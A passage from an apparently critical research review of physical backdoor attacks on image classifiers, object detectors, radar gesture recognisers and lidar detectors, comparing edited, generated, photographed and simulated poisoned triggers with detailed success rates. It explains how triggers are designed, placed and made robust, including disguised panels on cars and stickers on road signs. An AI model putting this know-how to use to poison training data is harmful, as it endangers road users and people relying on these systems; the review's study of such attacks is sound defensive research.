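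One goal was misclassification, in which a sign with the trigger is reported as a different sign of the attacker's choosing. The plain method is BadDet, an attack from 2022 that pastes the trigger onto an object and changes its label. Attack success rate here is the share of triggered signs that the detector reports as the attacker's target, in a box that sufficiently overlaps the sign. ("Sufficiently" means that the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover.)

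A detector can put two boxes on one object, so it may report both the attacker's target class and the true sign. Dunnett and colleagues therefore added the *true detection rate*, the share of triggered signs that the detector still reports correctly, which an attacker wants to be low. The table gives, in percentages, the attack success rate on edited images, the attack success rate on real signs, and the true detection rate on real signs. All results are for detectors trained and tested with the trigger in matching positions.

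| Detector | BadDet, edited → real | True sign still reported | MORPHING, edited → real | True sign still reported | BadDet+, edited → real | True sign still reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.25 → 79.79 | 81.24 | 59.98 → 76.71 | 82.72 | 96.41 → 85.16 | 44.41 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.74 → 94.06 | 99.01 | 70.62 → 75.72 | 83.98 | 97.77 → 89.80 | 26.79 |
| DINO | 94.05 → 79.83 | 22.18 | 22.32 → 42.12 | 34.32 | 95.74 → 81.54 | 18.53 |
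| YOLOv5 | 96.57 → 82.08 | 21.77 | 66.37 → 73.71 | 30.10 | 91.97 → 67.66 | 30.90 |

Plain pasting transfers well to real objects if measured only by attack success rate. BadDet's rate fell 13 to 15 points on three detectors and less than 2 points on Faster R-CNN. But Faster R-CNN still detected the true sign 99% of the time, so the attack almost never replaced that detection and instead added a false one beside it.

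The two rates together put limits on how often the attack really replaced the true sign. If *A* is the attack success rate, *T* the true detection rate and *R* the share of signs reported only as the target, then

$$A-T\ \le\ R\ \le\ \min(A,\ 1-T)$$

For BadDet on real signs, *R* is at most 1% on Faster R-CNN and 19% on FCOS. It lies between 58% and 78% on DINO, and between 60% and 78% on YOLOv5. The attack therefore had the least effect on the detector with the highest success rate. An extra label can still do harm, because a car's response to two labels on one sign depends on how the rest of its software chooses between them.

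These figures partly explain the disagreement with Doan and colleagues, because whether pasting "works" on a detector depends a good deal on whether the true sign has to disappear. The figures don't settle the disagreement, since in this comparison MORPHING had a lower success rate on real signs than BadDet on all four detectors. Dunnett and colleagues ran MORPHING on their own training data, and MORPHING's performance depends on the stock of objects and how crowded the scenes are.

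MORPHING's one advantage was that it alone worked better on real signs than on edited ones, by 5 to 20 points on every detector. One would expect this of a model that learned the trigger from photographs and was then tested on edited images showing a flat blue square. Tests on edited images can therefore underestimate an attack as well as overestimate it.

### Making the sign disappear

The other goal was disappearance, in which the detector should report nothing where the sign is. Success here means that the detector no longer reports the sign's true class. UBA, an attack from 2023, pastes the trigger and shrinks the annotated box to zero height and width. That can leave stray boxes near the object, so Dunnett and colleagues also tried simply deleting the annotation, a variant they call UBA Box. These are the success rates, in percent, on edited and then on real signs:

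| Detector | UBA | UBA Box | MORPHING | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 61.91 → 15.37 | 59.02 → 14.54 | 13.21 → 15.22 | 93.77 → 59.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.04 → 0.53 | 4.21 → 0.53 | 12.89 → 7.72 | 94.90 → 61.95 |
| DINO | 27.99 → 27.13 | 94.40 → 70.28 | 64.29 → 54.87 | 97.75 → 85.16 |
| YOLOv5 | 65.32 → 38.05 | 65.05 → 35.50 | 54.37 → 50.65 | 92.95 → 65.56 |

On FCOS, UBA fell from 62% with the pasted square to 15% with a real one, so the backdoor the model had learned from edited images mostly failed to transfer. On Faster R-CNN, the attack reached only 4% even on edited signs, so the model had learned little that could transfer. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025), which used recordings of real T-shirts, also found that Faster R-CNN resists poisoned data better than the YOLO detectors. The attack's weakness on Faster R-CNN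 thus seems to come from relying on poisoned data alone, whether the samples are edited or collected.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that disappearance attacks are consistently unreliable when the attacker controls only the data, but the DINO row is an exception. Deleting the annotations of edited signs was enough to make DINO miss 70% of the real signs. An attacker who cannot choose the victim's detector could not count on this result, but a defender who uses that kind of detector should not assume that the attack will be as unreliable as it was in the other rows.

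An attacker must do much more to reach the high figures in the last column. BadDet+ adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model confidently gives a triggered object its true class, and the penalty grows without limit as that confidence rises. An attacker can't add this penalty by planting pictures in a dataset, and has to run the training or tamper with it, as the outsourced trainer can. The experiments also poisoned half the images where enough suitable objects were available. Even so, BadDet+ lost between 13 and 34 points when the signs were real, and on YOLOv5 the plain BadDet attack was better at misclassification.

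Adding more poisoned data did not make up for a lack of control over the training. Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of the older attacks to as much as 100% of the usable images. FCOS and Faster R-CNN still detected some true signs alongside the false ones, and the disappearance attacks improved little unless clean accuracy fell sharply.

The edited and real tests used different photographs, so every change in the numbers between them includes the effect of any difference in streets, cameras and signs. Pasting blue squares onto clean frames from the real-sign recordings would have isolated the effect of the trigger. Training a detector on only collected samples would have shown how much editing weakens the attack. Without either experiment, the fall from 93% to 80% on FCOS is best read as the combined effect of a pasted trigger and an unfamiliar set of signs.

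### Why the real trigger can fail

Changes in apparent size are a difficulty on a road, where a sticker 40 metres away looks a quarter as wide as it does at 10 metres. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector called DETR with a pasted patch of one size, then varied the size in edited test images. When the patch was added to the pixels beneath it, the attack succeeded 76% of the time at the original size, about 30% at twice the width and about 20% at a fifth of the width. When the patch replaced those pixels, the rates were 87%, about 70% and below 10%.

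Position mattered even more. When Liu and colleagues pasted the patch in the same corner of every training image, it changed the labels of 85% of objects in test images with the patch in that corner. The success rate fell to about 4% when averaged over positions across the whole image, because the model had learned the patch's position as part of the trigger. This problem is easy to miss with a face recogniser, which usually receives a cropped face with the eyes in a predictable place. A detector receives the whole street scene, so the patch can appear anywhere in the image.

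The viewing angle also causes problems, because turning an object changes the direction of its edges and may reveal a side that no training picture showed. Weather and light change its colours and contrast. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, attribute the limited effectiveness of earlier lane attacks to their neglect of both viewpoint and environmental conditions. Their own trigger is a scatter of mud-like pixels with no fixed shape, so spots of many forms on the road or the lens can activate the backdoor.

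Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, measured some of these effects separately. Their trigger, a picture of a face, made a YOLOv5 detector miss a person in about 85% of tests on edited images. Moderate motion blur lowered this to 76%, and strong blur to 21%. Heavy artificial rain left it at 69%, since the drops rarely covered the whole trigger. Reducing the colour saturation by a fifth, which they used to simulate a change in lighting, lowered it to 55%. Saturation is a crude substitute for real lighting, which also causes shadows and glare, so the order of these effects is more informative than their size.

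The effect of editing traces is harder to measure because an experimenter cannot easily make a pasted trigger that differs from the real one only at its edge. Wenger's sunglasses experiment shows that an attack can succeed despite these traces. MORPHING got better results on real signs than on edited ones, which suggests that the trigger's appearance still affects a detector. Neither experiment separates the effect of the edge from that of the lighting and texture inside it.

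Extra detections are a separate problem, since the model can recognise the real trigger perfectly and still report the true sign. Detectors produce many candidate boxes for each object and then discard those that overlap, but they commonly compare only boxes with the same label, so a "stop" box and a "speed limit" box on the same sign can both remain. DINO belongs to a family of detectors that match each object to one prediction during training, which may be why BadDet replaced the true sign more often on DINO. Even so, DINO still reported the true class 58% of the time in Dunnett's edited tests with everyday objects instead of signs.

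### Varying the trigger during training

The usual remedy is to show the model the trigger in many different forms. Instead of one fixed picture of it, the attacker applies a random change *T* to the trigger in each poisoned sample, such as a new size, place, angle or brightness. In the two-part loss from the first section, the attack loss then becomes an average over these changes:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell(\theta,\,T(x'_j),\,y_t)\big]$$

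When the trigger's position and other properties vary across poisoned samples, a model that relies on the trigger being in one corner does badly on most of them, so training favours features that remain useful under all the changes. If the changes cover the conditions in which a camera will capture the real object, that object resembles another training variation. Someone who only contributes data can make these changes before submitting the images. An attacker who runs the training can also generate a new variation each time the model trains on an image.

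Matching the trigger's size to the object made the largest difference in the tests by Qian and colleagues. With a tenth of the training data poisoned, their attack succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 20% for their version of BadDet, which kept the trigger at a constant size. Four attacks that each varied a single property, such as rotation or brightness, succeeded 17% to 24% of the time. Some of the gap with BadDet may come from how Qian and colleagues set up BadDet, because Dunnett and colleagues describe it as already scaling its trigger to the object.

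Dunnett and colleagues saw a similar gain with Align, an attack that teaches a detector to treat anything with the trigger as background. Pasting its triggers at random sizes raised the disappearance rate from 33% to 55% on FCOS, from 38% to 62% on Faster R-CNN and from 32% to 80% on DINO. On DINO it also lowered the detector's ordinary score from 44 to 38, compared with 50 for a clean model, and a loss that large could reveal the attack.

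Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from all around and pasted the different views into training images at varied sizes and positions. Like MORPHING, this method starts with a short session with a real object and reuses the pictures many times. Pasting a patch alternately at two positions, with no other change, had raised the attack's average success rate across the image from 6% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the positions. The full method did much better than earlier attacks across positions, but the attacker runs the training and poisons 30% to 70% of the data.

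All of these gains come from tests on edited images, which can only show that a model tolerates the variations someone programmed. Dunnett's tests on real signs check the effect of position more directly. Detectors trained with the blue square at random places were tested on real signs with the square high, low or in both places. The misclassification rate for BadDet was between 6 points lower and 4 points higher than for detectors trained on the matching position. An attacker who doesn't know exactly where the sticker will end up therefore loses little by training on random positions.

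Qian and colleagues also searched for the disturbances that hid the trigger most, then trained the model to respond to the trigger despite them. The attack's success rate rose from 55% to 68% with reduced saturation and from 76% to 81% with moderate blur, but reached only 34% with strong blur. More varied training cannot restore trigger details that the camera has lost. The technique also requires control of training, because the worst disturbances depend on what the model has learned so far.

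### Triggers that are more than an object

Some newer triggers are harder to edit into training pictures than a sticker. For example, fluorescent ink on a traffic sign can serve as a trigger that activates only under particular lighting, so an attacker who pastes it in must reproduce how the ink looks under that light, on that surface and through that camera. Photographing the inked sign once under the right lamp and reusing the picture, as MORPHING does with its stock of pictures, would avoid much of the guesswork.

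Other attacks use the relation between objects as the trigger. *Phantom* uses an interaction between objects in the scene and exploits the step in which a detector discards overlapping boxes. The attack can change an object's label or position, or make objects appear or disappear, and the paper reports that it remains effective in physical environments. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial arrangement of objects and reports success rates above 97% on a standard image collection and real-world videos.

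A spatial relation has a practical advantage over a sticker because it can stay recognisable when the camera moves closer or the light changes, and an attacker may find suitable arrangements in existing pictures without pasting anything. The drawback, as with Wenger's bandana, is that ordinary objects come together by chance, so the more natural the arrangement, the more likely it is to activate the backdoor by accident.

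## Experiments with poisoned images made by generative models

Text-guided image models, which came into wide use in 2022, can avoid the repeated cut-outs and mismatched light of pasted triggers. Most are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps, each guided by a written description. Such a model can add a red flower to a photograph of a dog, drawing a new flower each time in a believable spot, with a shadow that fits the scene. It can also generate the whole image from a description alone.

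A description like "red flower" covers thousands of different flowers, so the model under attack has to learn a kind of object and respond to an example that wasn't in the training images. This works for an attacker who is happy to use any red flower, but less well for the intruder with one particular pair of sunglasses, because a backdoor learned from generated images of many different pairs would probably also admit strangers wearing other sunglasses.

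### Flowers, harnesses and strawberries

Wang and colleagues, who first posted their work in June 2023, believe they were the first to make physical triggers this way. They call the method VSSC, for a trigger that is visible, semantic (a real kind of thing), sample-specific (different in each picture) and compatible with the scene. A language model proposes everyday objects that would look natural beside the classes in the dataset. The system tries each object on a few pictures and drops the objects that the image editor draws badly. The editor then adds one of the remaining objects to the pictures the attacker wants to poison, and another model, which answers questions about images, checks that the object is there and fits in. The editor redoes any pictures that fail.

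The checks matter because image-editing models often fail. Wang and colleagues aimed for an injection rate of 10% when adding a food bag to photographs of dogs, but so few pictures passed that they reached only 0.91%. Leaving out the final check lowered the attack success rate on edited images by up to 10 percentage points.

They tested four triggers, two on a set of 15 dog breeds and two on a set of 11 kinds of food. For each trigger they took 100 photographs with the real object in the scene. These are the success rates, in percent, for a ResNet-18 network:

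| Trigger | Edited images, 5% injection | Real object, 5% | Real object, 10% | Real object, 20% | Real object, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower (dogs) | 95.65 | 65 | 79 | 83 | 89 |
| Harness (dogs) | 89.69 | 61 | 70 | 79 | 83 |
| Nuts (food) | 93.91 | 60 | 71 | 80 | 81 |
| Strawberry (food) | 91.15 | 62 | 69 | 72 | 83 |

At 5% injection, every trigger lost 29 to 34 points when the object was real. Injecting more poisoned samples recovered much of the loss. A second network, VGG19, gave similar results except at 30% injection, where nuts and strawberries rose from 75% and 72% to exactly 100%.

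Wang and colleagues also printed edited test pictures and photographed the prints. The flower backdoor still worked on 97.62% of the prints and the nuts backdoor on 93.33%, though these figures come from only 42 and 30 pictures. The camera therefore explains little of the drop to 60–65%, which must come mostly from the scenes, either because real flowers and nuts look different from the edited ones or because the surrounding dogs, plates and backgrounds do.

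Better editing tools reduced the loss. In tests with real objects, triggers drawn by a diffusion model worked better than pasted ones, and a more advanced editor worked better than an older one. The same was true in face verification, where a model decides whether two pictures show the same person. With 1% of about 500,000 training faces poisoned, real green glasses worked as a trigger 80.52% of the time after training on generative edits and 63.31% after training on semi-transparent overlays of the same glasses. The comparison includes no unpoisoned model, and two attacks with nearly invisible triggers scored about 49% on their own edited images, so some of each figure may be due to ordinary errors.

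In Wang and colleagues' tests on the object detector YOLOv4, a real lemon or beach ball made 97–99% of the objects in a photograph disappear from the output, about the same as in edited images. Attacks meant to change the objects' labels worked 70–80% of the time. Dunnett and colleagues found disappearance attacks unreliable when the attacker controls only the data, but they were trying to hide one sign that carried the trigger. VSSC removes every annotation from a poisoned picture, so the detector can learn the simpler rule of reporting nothing when a lemon appears anywhere in the picture.

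### Choosing, making and filtering

In December 2023, Yang and colleagues built on VSSC, keeping its three stages but changing each one. They wanted to spare researchers from having to stage and photograph poisoned samples. They estimated that poisoning 5% of ImageNet that way would take 65,000 photographs.

The first stage is choosing the trigger. VSSC's language model receives only the class names, so its suggestions can't reflect whether the dogs are indoors or swimming. Yang and colleagues instead used a model that examines each picture and suggests objects that could plausibly appear in it, then counted how often each object was suggested. They recommend one suggested moderately often, because an object that always appears beside dogs would activate the backdoor constantly, and one that never does would make a reviewer suspicious. They chose a book by this method and a tennis ball by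 their own judgement.

In the second stage, a generative model edits the dataset's photographs, as in VSSC. If the attacker has only the class names, the model instead generates every image from a description.

The third stage filters the candidates with ImageReward, a model that predicts how much people would like a generated picture, based on its quality and how well it matches the description. The attacker keeps as many of the top-ranked candidates as needed. Generated pictures scored higher than edited ones, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the generated ones would arouse less suspicion. The filter may also have a drawback, since it probably favours pictures in which the object is large and easy to recognise, and a backdoor that must work in the real world also requires training pictures in which the object is small or hard to recognise.

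### A tennis ball and a book

For the test, Yang and colleagues took five ImageNet classes (dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs), with 18,741 training photographs, and trained a ResNet-18 to answer "dog" whenever the trigger was present. They then photographed real examples of all five classes with seven phones and a camera. They took 332 pictures without a trigger, 606 with a tennis ball and 292 with a book. (The printed total for the book is 238, but the five classes add up to 292.)

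The table lists, in order, the percentage attack success rate on synthetic test images, the same rate on real photographs, and the percentage accuracy on real photographs without a trigger.

| Samples | Injection rate | Tennis ball, synthetic → real | Accuracy, real clean photos | Book, synthetic → real | Accuracy, real clean photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 5 | 76.8 → 80.53 | 81.65 | 75.6 → 66.47 | 79.2 |
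| Edited | 10 | 80.2 → 81.7 | 78.59 | 77 → 71.08 | 78.59 |
| Generated | 10 | 88.03 → 91.51 | 58.41 | 96.93 → 57.84 | 61.16 |
| Generated | 20 | 90.40 → 94.84 | 58.41 | 97.77 → 74.22 | 61.16 |
| Generated | 30 | 88.17 → 92.35 | 61.16 | 98.37 → 83.97 | 64.22 |
| Generated | 40 | 89.33 → 91.68 | 55.66 | 98.30 → 83.28 | 61.47 |
| Generated | 50 | 88.57 → 86.36 | 58.41 | 98.47 → 74.91 | 58.72 |

With edited samples, the tennis ball worked slightly better in real images than in edited ones, while the book lost 6 to 9 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each object varies. Tennis balls look much alike, so the edited version is close to the real ball used in the test. Books vary in colour and thickness, and a real one may resemble none of those in the training set. The results with generated samples fit this explanation. The book reached 97–98% on generated images and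 lost between 14 and 39 points on real ones, while the ball changed by less than 5 points in either direction.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Strawberries also look much alike, yet the strawberry backdoor lost 29 points in Wang's test. The ball and the book also differ in more than how much they vary. The editor usually made the ball small and put the book in the background, whereas the generator drew large objects in the foreground. Yang and colleagues cite the weak results for earrings in earlier work as support, but those were due to the earrings' position at the edge of the face. Some objects are harder to learn even from photographs, as Dao and colleagues found with the phone, so the image model may not be the cause of a low rate for a book.

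The published real success rates are probably a little too high. Almost all of them match a whole number of successes out of 601 pictures for the ball and 287 for the book, which are nearly the full totals for all five classes. The totals therefore seem to include pictures of dogs, and a correctly classified dog would count as a success even without a backdoor. If the model recognised every dog, its success rates on the other four classes after training on edited samples were about 73% and 75% for the ball, and about 60% and 66% for the book.

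The choice of "dog" as the target class may also raise the success rate of the tennis ball trigger. Dogs and tennis balls often appear together in ordinary photographs, so even an unpoisoned model might be more likely to predict "dog" when a ball is beside a chair. Yang and colleagues do not report the attack's success rate on an unpoisoned model, which would have measured this effect.

### The bait dataset

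The generated samples gave the highest real success rate, 94.84%, but models trained on them recognised only 56–64% of real objects without a trigger, compared with 79–82% for models trained on edited samples.

The drop on real photographs probably occurred because the clean training pictures were generated too. Yang and colleagues don't state this, but they imply it, since their attacker in this situation has class names but no images. Clean accuracy in these tests was around 99.6%, and values such as 99.57% don't correspond to a whole number of the 750 ImageNet photographs in the validation set. They do fit a test set of 3,000 pictures, so the clean test pictures were probably generated as well. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of diversity in generated images.

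Editing and generation are hard to compare in these tests because the models differ in much more than their poisoned samples. One learned what a chair looks like from photographs and the other from generated images. The tests also share only one injection rate, 10%, at which generation did better with the ball (91.51% against 81.7%) and worse with the book (57.84% against 71.08%). A fair test would add each kind of poisoned sample to the same set of real photographs.

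Low accuracy also makes the attack success rate harder to interpret. A model that misclassifies four in ten clean photographs will label some bags and chairs as dogs regardless of the trigger, and each such mistake counts as a successful attack when a ball is in the picture. With the book as the trigger, the success rate rose from 58% to 84% and then fell to 75% as the injection rate increased from 10% to 50%. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so these changes may be weak evidence of which injection rate works best.

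If an attacker publishes a bait dataset, a victim who tests the trained model on a held-back part of that dataset would see accuracy above 99% and have no reason to worry. Testing it on a few dozen of their own photographs would reveal the poor accuracy at once, though the victim might blame the generated images without suspecting a backdoor.

The false labels are easier to notice than the edits to the pictures. At a 10% injection rate in a dataset of this size, roughly a third of the pictures in the "dog" folder would show a cat, a bag, a bottle or a chair. In a test by Wang and colleagues, forty people could not reliably tell edited harnesses from real ones, but they judged only whether the picture looked tampered with. A reviewer who also reads the label would find the poisoned pictures much more easily. Yang and colleagues found flaws in the pictures themselves, some of which had no trigger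 or no main subject.

Yang and colleagues tested with pets and household objects, and image generators are trained on vast numbers of pictures of these. Poisoned images meant for medical researchers would probably be harder to make, because a generator trained on few scans would produce worse ones.

In later work, the attacker supplies the program that generates training pictures rather than the pictures themselves. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), the victim uses the attacker's image generator to produce extra training data. The pictures of one class contain a hidden trigger but still match the victim's descriptions, so the attack is clean-label. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes a similar attacker, who posts the generator on a popular model-hosting site and controls how often it produces a poisoned picture. Both schemes concern how poisoned samples reach the victim, which is separate from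 how well a real object activates the backdoor.

### Are these datasets as good as photographed ones?

Yang and colleagues conclude that their method produces a dataset "comparable to a real physical backdoor dataset" because their results resemble those of earlier studies. Real objects activated the backdoor at least about 60% of the time, objects of varied appearance worked less well, and defences had mixed success. But they trained no model on photographs of the same ball and book, so they could not measure how much worse the synthetic samples were than real ones. They also tested five very different classes, which a network can tell apart without relying much on fine detail.

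Separate studies allow a rough comparison of how many poisoned images each method needs. Dao and colleagues used 27 mislabelled photographs with a tennis ball as the trigger, and the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time. Yang and colleagues reached 80.53% with an injection rate of 5%, which is some 940 edited pictures, or 35 times as many. Most of that difference may have nothing to do with realism. The backdoor in the test by Yang and colleagues had to work on cats, bags, bottles and chairs rather than only on cats, and nobody has reported how few edited pictures would have been enough.

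The nearest thing to a matched comparison involves pasting. As a baseline for their own attack, Dao and colleagues trained models on the same number of mislabelled pictures with a digital image of the trigger pasted in, and tested them on the same photographs of real objects. These are the success rates, in percent, for photographed and then for pasted samples:

| Real trigger | Last layer retrained, photographed → pasted | Whole network retrained, photographed → pasted |
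|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.3 → 72.7 | 99.5 → 17.3 |
| Fake beard | 99.7 → 85.7 | 100 → 59.5 |
| Tennis ball | 89.9 → 72.6 | 73.0 → 26.6 |
| Phone | 77.9 → 35.0 | 56.4 → 1.2 |

Photographs did better in every comparison, often by a wide margin. The overlap between poisoned and test pictures gave them a small advantage, but in the animal test, where 27 to 30 of the roughly 470 pictures per object were poisoned, that overlap can explain only about 6 points.

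The result for sunglasses is far worse than Wenger and colleagues' result with pasted sunglasses. Those experiments used injection rates of up to 40%, compared with 0.29% here, and retrained only the final layers of the networks. Dao and colleagues argue that a model shown the same cut-out repeatedly memorises that exact pattern instead of learning the object. The table is consistent with this explanation, since for all four triggers the gap is wider when the whole network is trained, which leaves more room to memorise.

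A generative editor draws a different ball in every picture, which should make memorising a single pattern useless. Wang found that diffusion edits beat pasting on real photographs, which suggests that this variation helps. The editor may still leave traces that a model could learn, such as a texture common to everything it draws. The tennis ball results are evidence against heavy reliance on such traces, because real balls have none and worked about as well as synthetic ones. The 30-point losses in Wang's tests make such reliance more plausible there.

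Photographs and generative edits have each beaten pasted cut-outs in separate studies, but no published experiment appears to have compared the two directly, using the same objects, number of samples and real test pictures. The 2025 cone attack by Liao and colleagues also used generative edits, and it had no photographed training set for comparison either. Today's image models draw objects far more convincingly than the 2022 and 2023 models Yang and colleagues used, so Yang and colleagues' figures may understate what an attacker could now achieve.

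The animal dataset released by Dao and colleagues already contains the photographs needed to compare synthetic and physical poisoned samples directly. It has photographs of cats with a tennis ball, a phone and a book, and 330 photographs of cats without them. A generative model could edit the same three objects into the clean photographs. Models trained on each set of poisoned samples could then be tested on photographs kept out of training, to measure how much of the real trigger's effect a generative model can reproduce.

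## Experiments with simulated radar, lidar, thermal and robot data

An image generator can draw a tennis ball because it has trained on vast numbers of photographs. Nobody has a comparable collection of radar echoes from metal plates or laser pulses reflected by painted signs, so an attacker who wants synthetic samples for these sensors usually has to compute them from physics. Physical samples are also harder to collect, because they require special equipment and many repetitions. To train the gesture recogniser they later attacked, Bi and colleagues had three people perform six hand gestures 40 times each at 12 positions in front of a radar, producing 8,640 recordings.

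The trigger also has to suit the sensor. A thermal camera records heat, so the pattern on a colourful sticker mostly disappears. Radar passes through cloth, so it detects a metal plate under a shirt about as well as one worn over it. People can often spot sunglasses badly pasted into a photo, but they can't tell by eye whether a synthetic radar sample is realistic.

Simulators for all these sensors work in much the same way. They start with the position, shape and material of each surface in the scene. The material determines how much of the signal the surface sends back and in which directions. From this they compute the signal that reaches the sensor, allowing for distance and for surfaces hidden behind others. Finally, they apply the sensor's own processing, because the model under attack receives only the heatmap, grey image or point cloud made from the raw signal. An error at any step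 can leave a trace that only the simulated samples have, just as pasting leaves an edge.

### Planning a radar attack

The radar that Bi and colleagues used sends out pulses of rising frequency and mixes each echo with the outgoing signal. The difference in frequency gives the distance to whatever reflected the pulse. Further processing finds speed and direction, removes background echoes, and produces 32 heatmaps of distance against angle for each gesture. One network extracts features from each heatmap, and another uses the sequence of features to classify the gesture. After training on clean recordings, the system classified 99.42% of the test gestures correctly.

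The attacker wants a person who makes a pushing gesture with a piece of aluminium taped to the body to register as pulling. Bi and colleagues used a simulator to find where the aluminium would have the most effect. Working from ordinary video, a separate model built the mesh of triangles that represents the body, and the simulator added up the echoes from those that the radar could see. In simplified form, the signal at one receiving antenna is

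$$S(t)=\sum_i \frac{k\,g_i\,r_i\,A_i}{d_i\,d'_i}\;\exp\!\left(-j\,2\pi\gamma\,\frac{d_i+d'_i}{c}\,t\right)$$

Here *A* is the area of triangle *i*, *r* is the reflectivity of its material, and *g* is a gain factor. The distance from the transmitter to the triangle is *d*, and the distance from the triangle to the receiver is *d′*. The speed of light is *c*, and *k* and γ are constants of the radar. The fraction sets the strength of the echo, and the exponential encodes its delay. Aluminium reflects much more strongly than skin, so attaching a plate adds a few triangles with a high *r*.

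The formula covers only signals that travel to a surface and straight back. It leaves out echoes that bounce from the aluminium to an arm or a wall before they return, and some of these will reach the radar in a furnished room.

Simulating one gesture took about 0.87 seconds per virtual antenna, which is a transmitter-receiver pair that the software treats as a separate antenna. The radar has 86 virtual antennas, so a full gesture took about 75 seconds. At that speed, comparing a hundred positions for one gesture would take about two hours, and nothing would have to be taped to a person.

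For each position, Bi and colleagues fed the simulated heatmaps into their own copy of the recogniser. They favoured positions that changed the network's features a lot but the heatmaps only a little, since large changes to the heatmaps might lower clean accuracy. The best position changes as the hand moves, but the aluminium has to stay in one place, so they chose a compromise position, giving more weight to the heatmaps that most affect the recogniser's output.

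They identified those heatmaps with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output by including and omitting it in many combinations. This step needed only clean recordings and a trained recogniser, not the simulator.

After using the simulator to help plan the collection, the researchers recorded the data for poisoning with real aluminium. They performed each gesture nine times at each of the 12 positions, kept eight performances for testing and used the ninth for poisoning. To make a poisoned sample, they replaced up to 16 of the 32 heatmaps in a clean recording with heatmaps from the recording with aluminium, and gave the result a false label. Each poisoned sample therefore combines two real radar recordings, and none of the training data came from the simulator.

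In the main comparison, they replaced eight heatmaps in each poisoned sample. These are the real attack success rates:

| Position of the aluminium | Heatmaps replaced | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with the simulator | Chosen with SHAP | 84% |
| Poor, such as on the leg | Chosen with SHAP | 66% |
| Chosen with the simulator | The first eight | 57% |
| Poor, such as on the leg | The first eight | 48% |

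The two methods together raised the rate by 36 points, but the simulator contributed the smaller part. Using it to choose the plate's position added 18 points when SHAP had chosen the heatmaps and only 9 when SHAP had not. The alternative position, on the leg, was also weak, because few attackers would put the plate there to disrupt the recognition of hand gestures. A fairer test would compare the simulator's choice with the position a sensible person would guess.

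The attack was less effective when the two gestures involved different movements. Success was above 80% for turning a push into a pull or a left swipe into a right swipe, but only above 60% for turning a push into a swipe and above 70% for turning a push into a rotation. Clean accuracy fell to about 95% in the push-to-pull attack and 90% in the swipe attack, and an operator used to 99% might notice the drop. Hiding the plate under clothing barely changed the success rate, which was 82%.

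Bi and colleagues give the injection rate in these tests as 0.4 but do not state what it is a share of. If it means 40% of the training recordings of one gesture, then about a dozen recordings with aluminium were each reused nearly 40 times to supply some 460 poisoned samples. The attacks took place in a classroom, whereas the clean training data came from a dormitory hallway. If the poisoned recordings came from the classroom too, the model may have learned something about the room as well as the aluminium. The room cannot explain everything, though, because the plate's position also affected the results.

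A simulator used for planning needs only to rank the positions roughly correctly. Its heatmaps could be uniformly too strong or too weak and still indicate a good position, because the model never trains on them. Bi and colleagues report no comparison of simulated echoes with measured ones. This would be a serious omission if they had trained on simulated heatmaps, but it matters much less for planning. The omission also means the study provides no evidence about synthetic-to-physical transfer.

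### A simulated panel and a real one

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses and records how strongly each pulse comes back. This produces a cloud of points, each with a position and an intensity. A detector then draws three-dimensional boxes around the cars and people in the cloud.

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) simulated the trigger for training and then used a real one, which the radar study did not do. Their trigger is a flat panel coated with titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, and disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. The backdoor is meant to make the detector draw far too small a box around a car that carries the panel, or no box at all.

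The researchers chose the pigment using a formula that scores how well each material returns laser light. A mirror-like surface returns a strong pulse, but only when it faces the sensor almost directly. A rough, matt surface scatters light, so some of it comes back from most angles. The formula gives scattering 80% of the weight. Titanium dioxide scored highest, followed by aluminium, copper and paper.

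The next problem was the intensity of the simulated points. The Oren–Nayar model, a standard description of rough surfaces, predicts it from the angles at which light arrives and leaves, but an attacker who inserts a panel into existing scans does not know those angles. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore averaged over all of them:

$$R\approx\frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A+\frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

The reflectance *R* depends on ρ, the share of light that the surface scatters, and on *A* and *B*, which describe the surface's roughness. The factor 4/(3π) is the product of two averages, 1/π for the sideways angle and 4/3 for the tilt. With the values listed for titanium dioxide, *R* is about 0.26 at any angle.

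They also reduced the number of simulated points with distance, because a lidar's beams spread out and fewer of them hit a distant object. The numbers of rows and columns of points on the panel are each inversely proportional to distance, so a panel twice as far away has a quarter of the points, down to a fixed minimum.

Chaturvedi and colleagues added the simulated panel to 15% of the 3,712 training scans in KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Only the panel is simulated, since the rest of each scan is a real recording. They then built the panel, attached it to a vehicle and recorded it outdoors with sensors arranged as in KITTI. The table gives the success rate, in percent, at shrinking the box around the car when the panel was real:

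| Detector | Full simulation | No model of intensity | No adjustment for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 93.87 | 84.35 | 79.59 |
| SECOND | 94.00 | 57.14 | 79.59 |
| PointPillars | 90.23 | 53.06 | 85.68 |
| MVX-Net (lidar and camera) | 95.91 | 81.63 | 79.59 |

Three earlier attacks, adapted to use the same panel, reached between 34% and 63%. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that removing either part of the simulation causes a loss of roughly 10–15%, but without the intensity model the loss was 37 points for both SECOND and PointPillars.

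This is the best evidence outside ordinary cameras that a simulated trigger can plant a backdoor that a real one activates. However, the test was probably small. The researchers collected about 500 recordings with the panel, but most of the figures in the table correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 49. The results by viewing angle fit 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28, which also add up to 49. The definition of success is unclear too, because it refers to the proportion by which boxes shrink, while the figures look like counts of recordings.

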